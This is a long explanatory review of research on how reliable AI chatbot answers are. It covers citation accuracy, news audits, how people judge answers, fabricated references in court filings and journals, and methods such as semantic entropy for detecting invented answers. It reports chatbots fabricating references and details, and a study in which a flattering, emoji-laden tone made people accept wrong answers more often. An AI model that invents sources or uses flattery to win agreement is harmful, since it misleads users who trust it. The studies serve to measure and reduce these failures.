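One advantage of an assistant is that it can reject the question. In 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot caught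 the false premise. Across all the questions, the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026).

This is encouraging, but 30 questions is a small test, and it probably didn't cover true data voids, because accurate reports about the monastery were presumably available by August. A new rumour, or one too obscure for anyone to debunk, would be a harder test.

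### Reading the pages

The results also depend on which search engine the assistant uses. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but never appeared in Claude's. DeepSeek's results often included Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site that didn't appear in the others' results. Two assistants that send the same query may therefore retrieve quite different information.

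Once the pages are in the prompt, the answer depends on how closely the model follows them. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the danger of following them. Developers usually teach a model to search during post-training, but Ponkshe and colleagues inserted search queries and results into the pretraining text of small models. For factual questions, searching can replace a great deal of memorising. One of their models, with 400 million weights, answered more questions correctly on average with search than a 3-billion-weight model did without it, although the larger model had used about 6,700 times as much computation in pretraining.

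Models pretrained this way also relied more on the text they retrieved, even when the researchers supplied text that contradicted well-known facts. Ponkshe and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the same tendency makes a model repeat false claims from unreliable sites. A model that relies too much on its weights, however, gives outdated answers.

Web pages don't always answer health questions more accurately than a model does from its training alone. A 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, which CiTIUS's *From 'Dr. Google' to ChatGPT* describes for general readers, compared search engines with language models on 150 health questions. The models answered about 80 percent correctly and the search engines 50 to 70 percent, according to *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*. These were yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score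 about 50 percent. A search engine returns pages rather than a yes or no, so its score also depends on how the researchers worked out an answer from those pages.

So the top results for a health question may be less accurate than the answer a model would give without them. Evidence in the prompt also made ChatGPT less accurate in Koopman and Zuccon's study. Good documents improve accuracy, particularly for small models. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* notes that in large medical benchmarks, retrieval has raised smaller models to the level of larger ones. These retrieval systems often draw on vetted sources such as clinical guidelines, whereas an open web search returns whatever ranks well.

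### Do the citations exist?

Web search mostly solves the problem of invented references, because the model can copy the address of a page it has just found. In the donated conversations, 95 to 100 percent of cited links came from the search results.

Amani and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages existed. They counted a link as fabricated if the site returned a "page not found" error and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. Only 1 to 2 percent of links met both conditions. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers left out links they couldn't check, such as those on sites that blocked their software, or lower, because the Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page that ever existed.

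ChatGPT cited 13 percent of the links in its search results, DeepSeek 34 percent and Grok less than 2 percent. The assistants tended to pick pages from high-ranking sites. Amani and colleagues describe these sites as more authoritative, but the Tranco ranking they used measures popularity, and a popular site such as Reddit contains both expert advice and nonsense.

### Do the citations support the claims?

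A real link may not support the sentence it follows. To test this, Amani and colleagues split each answer into single claims and used a model to check each one against the text of the linked pages. People agreed with the model's verdicts 93 percent of the time.

The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30 to 46 percent of cases, depending on the assistant and the setting. For other claims, the support was in a citation elsewhere in the answer, or in a page that the assistant had found but not cited. Such pages supported between 14 and 53 percent of all claims for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The highest figure is probably Grok's, since it cited so little.

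At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any page the search returned. The model may have produced these from its weights, as it would without web search. These claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they scored 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the adjacent citation. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek (3.92 against 4.17), and there was too little data to be sure of a gap for Claude.

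Claims labeled "no support" may still be true. Some may be common knowledge, and the researchers' software may have failed to read a page that contained the evidence. But a reader who sees links throughout an answer will reasonably assume that they support all of it.

### News answers

In the largest test by human experts, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news (*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). The questions were ordinary ones, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", and the journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW.

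Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 31 percent of the answers had serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions. Twenty percent had major inaccuracies, including fabricated details and outdated information, although the 45 percent figure is sometimes quoted as if almost half the answers were false.

Gemini accounts for much of the total. In its press release, the EBU (2025) reports significant problems in 76 percent of Gemini's answers. If each assistant wrote a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent. The difference was mainly in sourcing. ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of Gemini's answers and fewer than 25 percent of any other assistant's. All four assistants could search the web, so how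 a company builds the search and citation steps makes a large difference.

The graders worked for organisations that want credit for their reporting, so they may have judged sourcing more strictly than ordinary readers would. But some of the faults are hard to excuse. The study's accompanying BBC/EBU toolkit lists invented links, false statements about whether a source was available, and syndicated stories credited to the wrong publisher. It also lists answers that change more than they should with the wording of the prompt.

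The BBC had run a smaller test earlier in 2025. Between that test and the international study, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent, ASIS International reports. Nobody appears to have repeated the international study since then, although all four companies have released better models. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the 2025 figures to call for regulation, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

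Smaller tests from 2026 suggest that plain factual errors have become less common than errors of context. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots often had the facts right but handled context and judgement poorly. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions.

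The chatbots named their sources less consistently, and they sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. A citation won't necessarily expose this mistake, because the linked page may state the rule correctly for England while the user lives in Scotland. The user would have to open the page to notice, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

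## Can people tell an invented answer from a true one?

A reader who doesn't open the linked pages has to judge an answer by its text. Invented answers are as fluent as true ones, but the text may still contain other clues, such as its length, hedges and citations. Researchers have tested how well people use these clues.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability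 it gave to "true". They chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right.

In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect judgement would give 1.

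| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than guessing. Their estimates were also further from the models' true accuracy than the models' own confidence was. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by sorting the estimates into bands and comparing the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct:

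calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of estimates in band *m* and *N* is the total. If readers are 90 percent confident in a group of answers and 60 percent of them are correct, the group has a gap of 30 points. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' error came from overconfidence.

The models' scores show that useful information about accuracy existed but the explanations didn't convey it. Still, a score of 0.78 is well short of perfect, so a reader who could see the model's confidence would still make many mistakes. Experts and people who are free to check answers should do better than the participants, because most participants knew little about the subjects and the trivia group was told not to look anything up.

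In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long versions were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest were a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence. Many models in the Phare tests were less likely to correct a false claim when told to be brief, but extra length evidently makes a wrong answer more convincing.

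### Hedges and a friendly tone

People were less confident in an answer after "I am not sure" than after "I am somewhat sure", and most confident after "I am sure". Without running a new test, Steyvers and colleagues then recalculated the results using only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In that subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve the answers that people chose for themselves, probably because someone who doubts an answer still needs to know a better one.

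The hedges of models in ordinary use match their confidence much less closely. A hedge is a reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is little evidence that the answer is right, because most of the wrong answers in the test by Sadi and colleagues had no hedge.

Features unrelated to accuracy also affect how much people trust an answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Chiesurin and colleagues in which answers seemed more faithful when they repeated the user's words. This could make the answer to a leading question especially persuasive.

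In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of a friendly tone. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 with web search. For each person, the chatbot's prepared answers were right on three questions and wrong on three. About half the participants got neutral answers. The rest got the same content with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

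The warm tone about doubled the odds that people accepted a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues emphasise this result because it was statistically significant, while the effect on right answers narrowly missed significance. But the two effects were nearly the same size (odds ratios of 2.1 and 1.9, calculated from their figures), so friendliness probably makes people more inclined to agree in general, which does harm only when the answer is wrong.

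### Chatbots against search engines

A search engine shows several sources side by side, which might make errors easier to notice. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), later revised as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). They gave 90 people five pairs of SUVs and asked them to choose the better car in each pair for a delivery business, which was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used a search engine and others used GPT-3.5, which answered without searching the web. For one car in the last pair, GPT-3.5 tended to get the cargo space wrong by giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

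Three other trials compared chatbots with search engines on different tasks. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024) asked 60 people to work out where street-level images were taken, using either Bing or Bing Chat. In *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions had 1,503 Americans pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks using ChatGPT or Google. Khodakov's master's thesis, *Comparing User Behavior in Information Retrieval Using Traditional Search Engines and LLMs*, compared Grok 4.3 with DuckDuckGo.

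| Trial | Task | With a model | With a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Four easy pairs of cars | 95% correct | 92% correct |
| Spatharioti and colleagues | The pair GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong | 47% correct | 93% correct |
| Wazzan and colleagues | Locating images | 2,725 of 5,000 points | 3,189 of 5,000 points |
| Nuremberg Institute | Choosing a theme park | 59% correct | 39% correct |
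| Khodakov | Tracing a student's thesis; identifying apple diseases | Very low | Very low; no significant difference |

Khodakov warns that the thesis tasks were probably too hard to reveal any difference. Yazan and colleagues summarise a stronger null result from Liang and colleagues. Across 24 tasks, people performed equally well with Bing Chat and Bing Search but felt more successful with Bing Chat. People were also quicker with the model in most of these trials. In the car experiment, they took 1.6 minutes per task with it instead of 3.4 and rated the experience 4.4 out of 5 instead of 3.1.

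Much of the variation comes from whether the model was right. On the last pair of cars, 27 of the 51 people using GPT-3.5 got a wrong answer from it, and all of them chose the wrong car. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right car. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, and the GPT-3.5 users rated their tool as reliable as the search group rated theirs.

The wording of the prompt determined which answer some of them saw. Of the 30 people who sent only one prompt for that pair, 23 got a wrong answer and seven got a right one. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions, while the seven tended to put it in their own words. The tool always gave the same response to the same prompt, so random variation in its responses can't explain the difference. But seven people and one car are too few to show that rewording a question usually helps.

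In the image trial, the search engine had an advantage unrelated to trust. When participants looked up the gas company "Camuzzi gas del sur", Bing Chat correctly said it was in Argentina, but Bing showed a map of the city of Ushuaia, which solved the task. The overall difference was barely statistically significant, and better systems have since replaced Bing Chat.

Questions made up 17 percent of Bing queries, compared with 73 percent of Bing Chat prompts. When a first attempt failed, Bing users tended to add terms, while Bing Chat users more often rephrased the same request without adding much. Over half of the Bing Chat users said finding the right wording was a challenge. Adding a detail that identifies the place is usually better than rephrasing.

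### Marking doubtful numbers

Spatharioti and colleagues also tried warning people about doubtful figures. In a second experiment, 120 people used the older GPT-3 to compare cars, and some saw a red highlight on any measurement that the model had given a probability of 50 percent or less. On the pair that the model tended to get wrong, 26 percent of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53 percent of those who saw red highlights and 58 percent of those who also saw green highlights on the other numbers.

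The highlights worked by making people ask again. Among those who began the misleading task by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 people with highlights sent a meaningful follow-up, compared with 2 of 19 without them. However, asking again was unusually effective in this study because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every prompt in that task except the first, so a second attempt would normally fix the error. They also set up the task so that the errors had low probabilities. This kind of highlighting would mark high-probability fabrications, such as those Kazei found, as safe.

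Warnings in words can help too. Spatharioti and colleagues report that in a 2024 study of medical questions by Kim and colleagues, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers, although the effect depended on the exact phrase. Participants could also search the web. According to Yazan and colleagues, searching made them more accurate, but they still did worse than people who had no AI answer.

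### Good medical knowledge, poor results

Someone can also get a poor result from a model that has the right knowledge. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which Bean and colleagues showed this. They wrote scenarios for ten medical conditions and gave them in full to GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. The models identified the condition 95 percent of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, 56 percent of the time.

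Almost 1,300 volunteers then worked through the scenarios, each using one of the models or another method, usually a search engine. Those who used a model identified the condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right action about 44 percent of the time. Those who used a search engine identified the condition more than 40 percent of the time, a statistically significant advantage.

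Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory behind the study, attributes most of the loss to the way people and models interacted. People gave information gradually instead of all at once, so the models often had only part of the case. In some conversations the models gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

The way people describe their symptoms can change the advice they get. In two conversations, volunteers described the same kind of stroke, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice to seek help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and was told that it might be a migraine and that they should rest in a dark room, advice that could be fatal.

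The two descriptions don't mean the same thing, although Science News presents the difference as a small change in wording with an unexplained effect. The second volunteer left out the sudden onset, which is one of the main signs that distinguish this kind of stroke from a migraine. The case is therefore closer to a question with a missing detail than to a paraphrase. A careful doctor would have asked how the headache began, and a good assistant should too.

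The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask more follow-up questions. The volunteers were also acting out a script, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. Still, a model's score on complete written cases is a poor guide to how well the public will do when using it.

### How often people check

Several of these studies recorded whether people checked other sources. In the Nuremberg Institute's trial, 12 percent of ChatGPT users visited another website, compared with 73 percent of Google users. Khodakov cites a Bing Chat study by Liang and colleagues, in which people checked no source other than the answer in 53 percent of searches. Wazzan and colleagues report that none of their participants used the "Learn more" links that came with every Bing Chat answer, though participants had only two minutes per image, which left little time for reading.

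Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record the pages people opened. About 28 percent of participants used only the chatbot for all six questions, while 41 percent opened ordinary web pages for all six. Only 1 percent of the ordinary pages they visited came from links the chatbot supplied. People who wanted to check an answer almost always ran their own search. Participants knew the extension was recording them and earned a small bonus for accuracy, so people probably check less in everyday use.

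Whether people opened another page to check the chatbot's answer depended on the person, mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. Whether the answer was right or wrong made no measurable difference. If people could sense a false answer, we would expect them to check false answers more often.

Checking ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate either. The researchers had picked each wrong answer from the most common misleading claims in search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that agreed with the chatbot. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

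People seem to recognise that sources are a weak point. Müller and colleagues had 193 participants rate chatbots after sessions meant to provoke fabrication. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated factual accuracy 0.34 on average, but the verifiability of sources only 0.18. The study didn't check whether the answers were true, so it doesn't show how accurate these ratings were.

### Invented citations in courts and journals

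Invented references have reached both courts and journals, even though lawyers and scientists are trained to check them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions on material that AI fabricated. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it tripled in under ten months.

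An older copy of the database listed 1,398 cases in early May 2026. By these figures, the total grew by about five cases a day both before and after May, which suggests that the rate has levelled off. The database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material, so it misses invented citations that nobody noticed. It makes a few exceptions for cases where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) keeps a separate list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

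Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, but professionals make the same mistake. A blog post, *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case in the High Court in England. The reference apparently came from an AI response during an internet search. Such mistakes can also affect people who never used AI. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on invented authorities, according to Charlotin's database.

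For research papers, the best count comes from Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), whose letter *Fabricated citations* in *The Lancet* reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They looked for references whose titles match no existing publication. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rates:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
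|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Fabricated references are still rare. The audit found 4,046 among the 97.1 million references it could verify, about one in 24,000, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. They do more harm than one would expect from so small a share because they often appear in review articles that shape clinical guidelines, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

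Topaz and colleagues note that fabricated references can come from deliberate misconduct or paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research, as well as from AI. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how many references matched no known publication before language models were common, and attributes only the increase since then to AI. This excludes errors from typing mistakes and incomplete catalogues, but it doesn't exclude fake references from any growth in paper mills over the same period.

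Invented references differ slightly from real ones on average. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 references from ten models and found that the invented ones listed fewer authors. A program that saw only the text of a reference scored 0.88 at separating real from invented, on the same scale where readers of explanations scored about 0.6. Many real papers have only one or two authors, so the number of authors is of little help in judging a single reference. The models also produced no formal references in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any, so having asked for citations is a reason to check them.

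The people who wrote the documents in the court cases and the audit probably didn't look up the references, and the correct formatting gave them no reason to. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes. Neither the court cases nor the audit shows that experts are unable to recognise an invented reference.

### When trust is justified

Distrust also has drawbacks. The 59 percent of ChatGPT users who chose the right theme park would, on average, have done worse with Google, even though few of them checked anything. The Nuremberg Institute found that ChatGPT's advantage was greatest when the relevant information was hard to find, which is also when a model can save the most effort. In the study of 150 health questions, models also answered more accurately than search engines.

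Rejecting a correct answer is called underreliance. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. For each standard deviation of extra doubt, the odds of accepting an answer fell by about 85 percent when it was wrong and about 79 percent when it was right (calculated from their coefficients). People rated how hard the question was for the chatbot after they had answered, so some may have rejected its answer first and then called the question too hard.

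Experiments like this one, in which half of the chatbot's answers were wrong by design, make distrust look more useful than it usually is. Suppose a reader rejects 30 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones. If 50 of 100 answers are wrong, the reader rejects 15 wrong and 10 right. If only 10 are wrong, the same reader rejects 3 wrong and 18 right. Yazan and colleagues had trouble finding questions that current models get wrong. They had planned to use questions that earlier models had failed, but newer models answered most of those correctly, so the team wrote five of the six questions itself.

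People who overrule a model also need a better answer. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

Looking something up is usually more reliable than guessing, but it can also mislead. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading articles became 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate them as true.

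## Which ways of rewording and checking improve reliability?

A reader who can't judge an answer from its text can reword the question, ask it again, look for a source, or tell the model it may decline to answer. Researchers have tested some of these methods far more thoroughly than others.

### Choosing a rewrite for each question

Having a model reword a question before answering it goes back at least to *Rephrase and Respond* (2023). Faghih and colleagues tried a later version, self-paraphrasing, which mainly made most models less likely to abstain. Both methods treat every question alike, although a tangled question may need simplifying and a vague one may need more detail.

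In *No One Size Fits All*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2026) built QueryBandits, a system that chooses between five ways of rewording a question. It uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options works best. GPT-4o identifies which of 17 features a question has, such as specialist content. The algorithm picks one of the five ways, and GPT-4o rewords the question that way and answers it. The algorithm receives a reward that depends mostly on a judge model's verdict and partly on how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. It uses the reward to update its estimate of how well that kind of rewording suits questions with those features.

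In one example, a question left the lower end of a range unclear, and GPT-4o counted eight whole numbers in the range. After a rewrite spelled out both ends, the model correctly counted nine. The table gives the average accuracy across 16 test sets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 68.1% |
| Always paraphrase | 68.2% |
| Always simplify | 68.2% |
| Always resolve vague references | 66.1% |
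| Always define terms | 65.8% |
| Always add detail | 61.9% |
| Best algorithm that ignores the question's features | 75.6% |
| Best algorithm that uses them | 76.6% |

Rewriting every question in the same way didn't help, and always adding detail lowered accuracy by 6 points. This is consistent with the advice to name the referent, because a user who adds the name of an award knows which award they mean, whereas the rewriting model had to guess which details mattered.

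The scores in the last two rows are much better but hard to explain. An algorithm that ignores the features can only decide how often to use each rewrite, so it shouldn't beat the best single rewrite for each test set. The best single rewrites would average about 69 percent, but the algorithm reached 75.6. Something other than the choice of rewrite must account for at least part of the 8.5-point gain.

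Cho and colleagues also kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in the original wording but got wrong in one to three of five rewordings. They then tested the system on reworded versions, so the experiment measures how well rewriting fixes a wording that happens to cause a wrong answer. When they used the original wordings, rewriting rarely improved accuracy, which they suspect is because GPT-4o has memorised the benchmarks.

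Their headline figures, leads of 42.6 percent over paraphrasing and 60.3 percent over adding detail, are differences in how often each method earned a higher reward than no rewriting, not differences in accuracy. Calculating the reward also requires a reference answer, so a company could train such a system on questions it can already answer, but a person with one unanswered question can't.

### Training on difficult paraphrases

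Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, tried to make the model less sensitive to wording. They first trained a small model to write paraphrases that cause errors. A paraphrase earned no reward if a judge model found that it changed the meaning. The others earned more reward the more they differed from each other. In a second stage of training, they also earned more for leading a model to a wrong answer on a question it had answered correctly.

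These paraphrases affect strong models too. GPT-5 originally answered 5,437 questions correctly in SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. It got 9.9 percent of them wrong when given one of the new paraphrases, and 26.0 percent wrong for at least one of five paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 34.8 and 71.1 percent.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B further on difficult paraphrases of SimpleQuestions. The table shows its results before and after, on test paraphrases that a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote.

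| Measure | SimpleQuestions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over paraphrases | 21.6% → 26.3% | 15.9% → 17.9% |
| Correct in every paraphrase | 5.7% → 18.3% | 6.1% → 10.6% |
| Correct in at least one paraphrase | 42.0% → 36.0% | 26.5% → 24.5% |

On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in some wordings but not in others fell from 36.3 to 17.6 percent after training. The share answered correctly in every wording rose by about two thirds of that drop, and the share answered correctly in none rose by the other third. The trained model is more dependable, but rewording a question is less likely to expose the errors it still makes.

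Yu and colleagues call this test preliminary. Their main results don't include a model trained on ordinary paraphrases, so some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of question.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

When a model has no fact to recall, it will often give a different answer if asked again. Making it begin its answer with different words can have the same effect. In an example from *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025), a model gave 1839 as the birth year of the plaintiff in an 1892 patent case about barbed wire, but gave 1845 when its answer had to begin with "I am not sure but it could be". The correct year was 1813. The model correctly answered that Leeds stopped being called Elmet in the seventh century, both with and without that opening.

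Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. The model answers the same question several times, with random sampling. A second model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. (This is the simpler of their two versions, which doesn't need the model's token probabilities.)

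Suppose a model answers the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt award five times, with "Michio Sugeno", "It was Michio Sugeno", "Professor Sugeno received it", "John Hopfield" and "Teuvo Kohonen". The first three mean the same, so grouping the answers by meaning gives three groups with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95. If the software compared words instead of meanings, it would count five different answers, and the entropy would be 1.61, the maximum for five answers.

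| Five answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All name Sugeno | 5 | 0 |
| All name Hopfield | 5 | 0 |
| Four name Sugeno, one names Hopfield | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| The example above | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| Five different people | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

A user can count the different answers instead of using the formula and get much the same warning. It is better to ask the question in a new conversation each time, because an earlier answer in the same conversation becomes part of the prompt and makes the model more likely to repeat it.

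Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the answers' wording. Chance would score 0.5. Semantic entropy can also flag right answers as unreliable. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a satellite television service as "1998" and then as "1 October 1998", the software put the answers in different groups, though both were right.

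### How well the method works on newer models

Later tests have been less favourable. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that many detection methods did much worse when a judge model was used instead of word overlap to identify wrong answers. Semantic entropy was the most stable method, but measuring how much the answers varied in length worked almost as well for one of the two models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods under the same conditions, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.4, the newest model in these tests.

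| Test | Models | Semantic entropy | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral | 0.79 | 0.69 (entropy of wordings) |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.75 (variation in length) |
| Li and colleagues | Four Llama and Qwen models, 3 to 14 billion weights | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.67 to 0.76 (token probabilities of one answer) |
| Pawar and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.56 to 0.81 (token probabilities of repeated answers) |

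The rows come from tests with different questions, so they don't measure a steady decline. Li and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and questions about a supplied passage, and sampled five answers instead of ten. Still, in their test a method that needs only one answer did better than one that needs several, and it used much less computation. Combining signals may work better than using one alone. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for the best run of a system that uses 31 signals, including whether the answer survives paraphrasing.

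Semantic entropy failed on GPT-5.4 largely because the answers to a question all fell into one group, which makes the entropy zero. This happened for 39 to 99 percent of the questions that models got wrong, depending on the question set. Some of those answers may have differed more than the grouping showed. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a similarity score instead of checking whether each implied the other, and two sentences that differ only in a figure can score as very similar. On summaries of financial texts, a version that measured degrees of similarity scored 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the standard version, so the answers there did differ in ways the grouping missed.

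Comparing answers can still work well with leading models. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tried removed most of the errors in three of four models, but it also removed some correct answers.

### Errors that repeat

All these checks can miss a false answer that the model gives consistently, as the second row of the entropy table shows. Five answers naming Hopfield get the same score as five naming Sugeno, because the formula uses only how often each answer occurs. If a model gives a common misconception 98 percent of the time, a user who asks five times will see all five answers agree on it about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵).

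Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in 15 further attempts from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow almost automatically from how they sorted the errors. More importantly, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

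Asking a different model helps catch some repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time, though it wasn't necessarily right the rest of the time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When one model kept giving the same answer, the others disagreed with it more if the answer was wrong. Comparing models won't catch a myth that both learned from the web, because they will agree on it.

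Rewording corrects some errors that look stable in one wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, put each question in 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings, and sorted the confident errors by whether any version produced the right answer. About ten paraphrases were usually enough to sort an error. Methods for reducing fabrication worked much better on errors that some version corrected than on errors that none did. (They call the second kind confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, which is nearly the opposite.)

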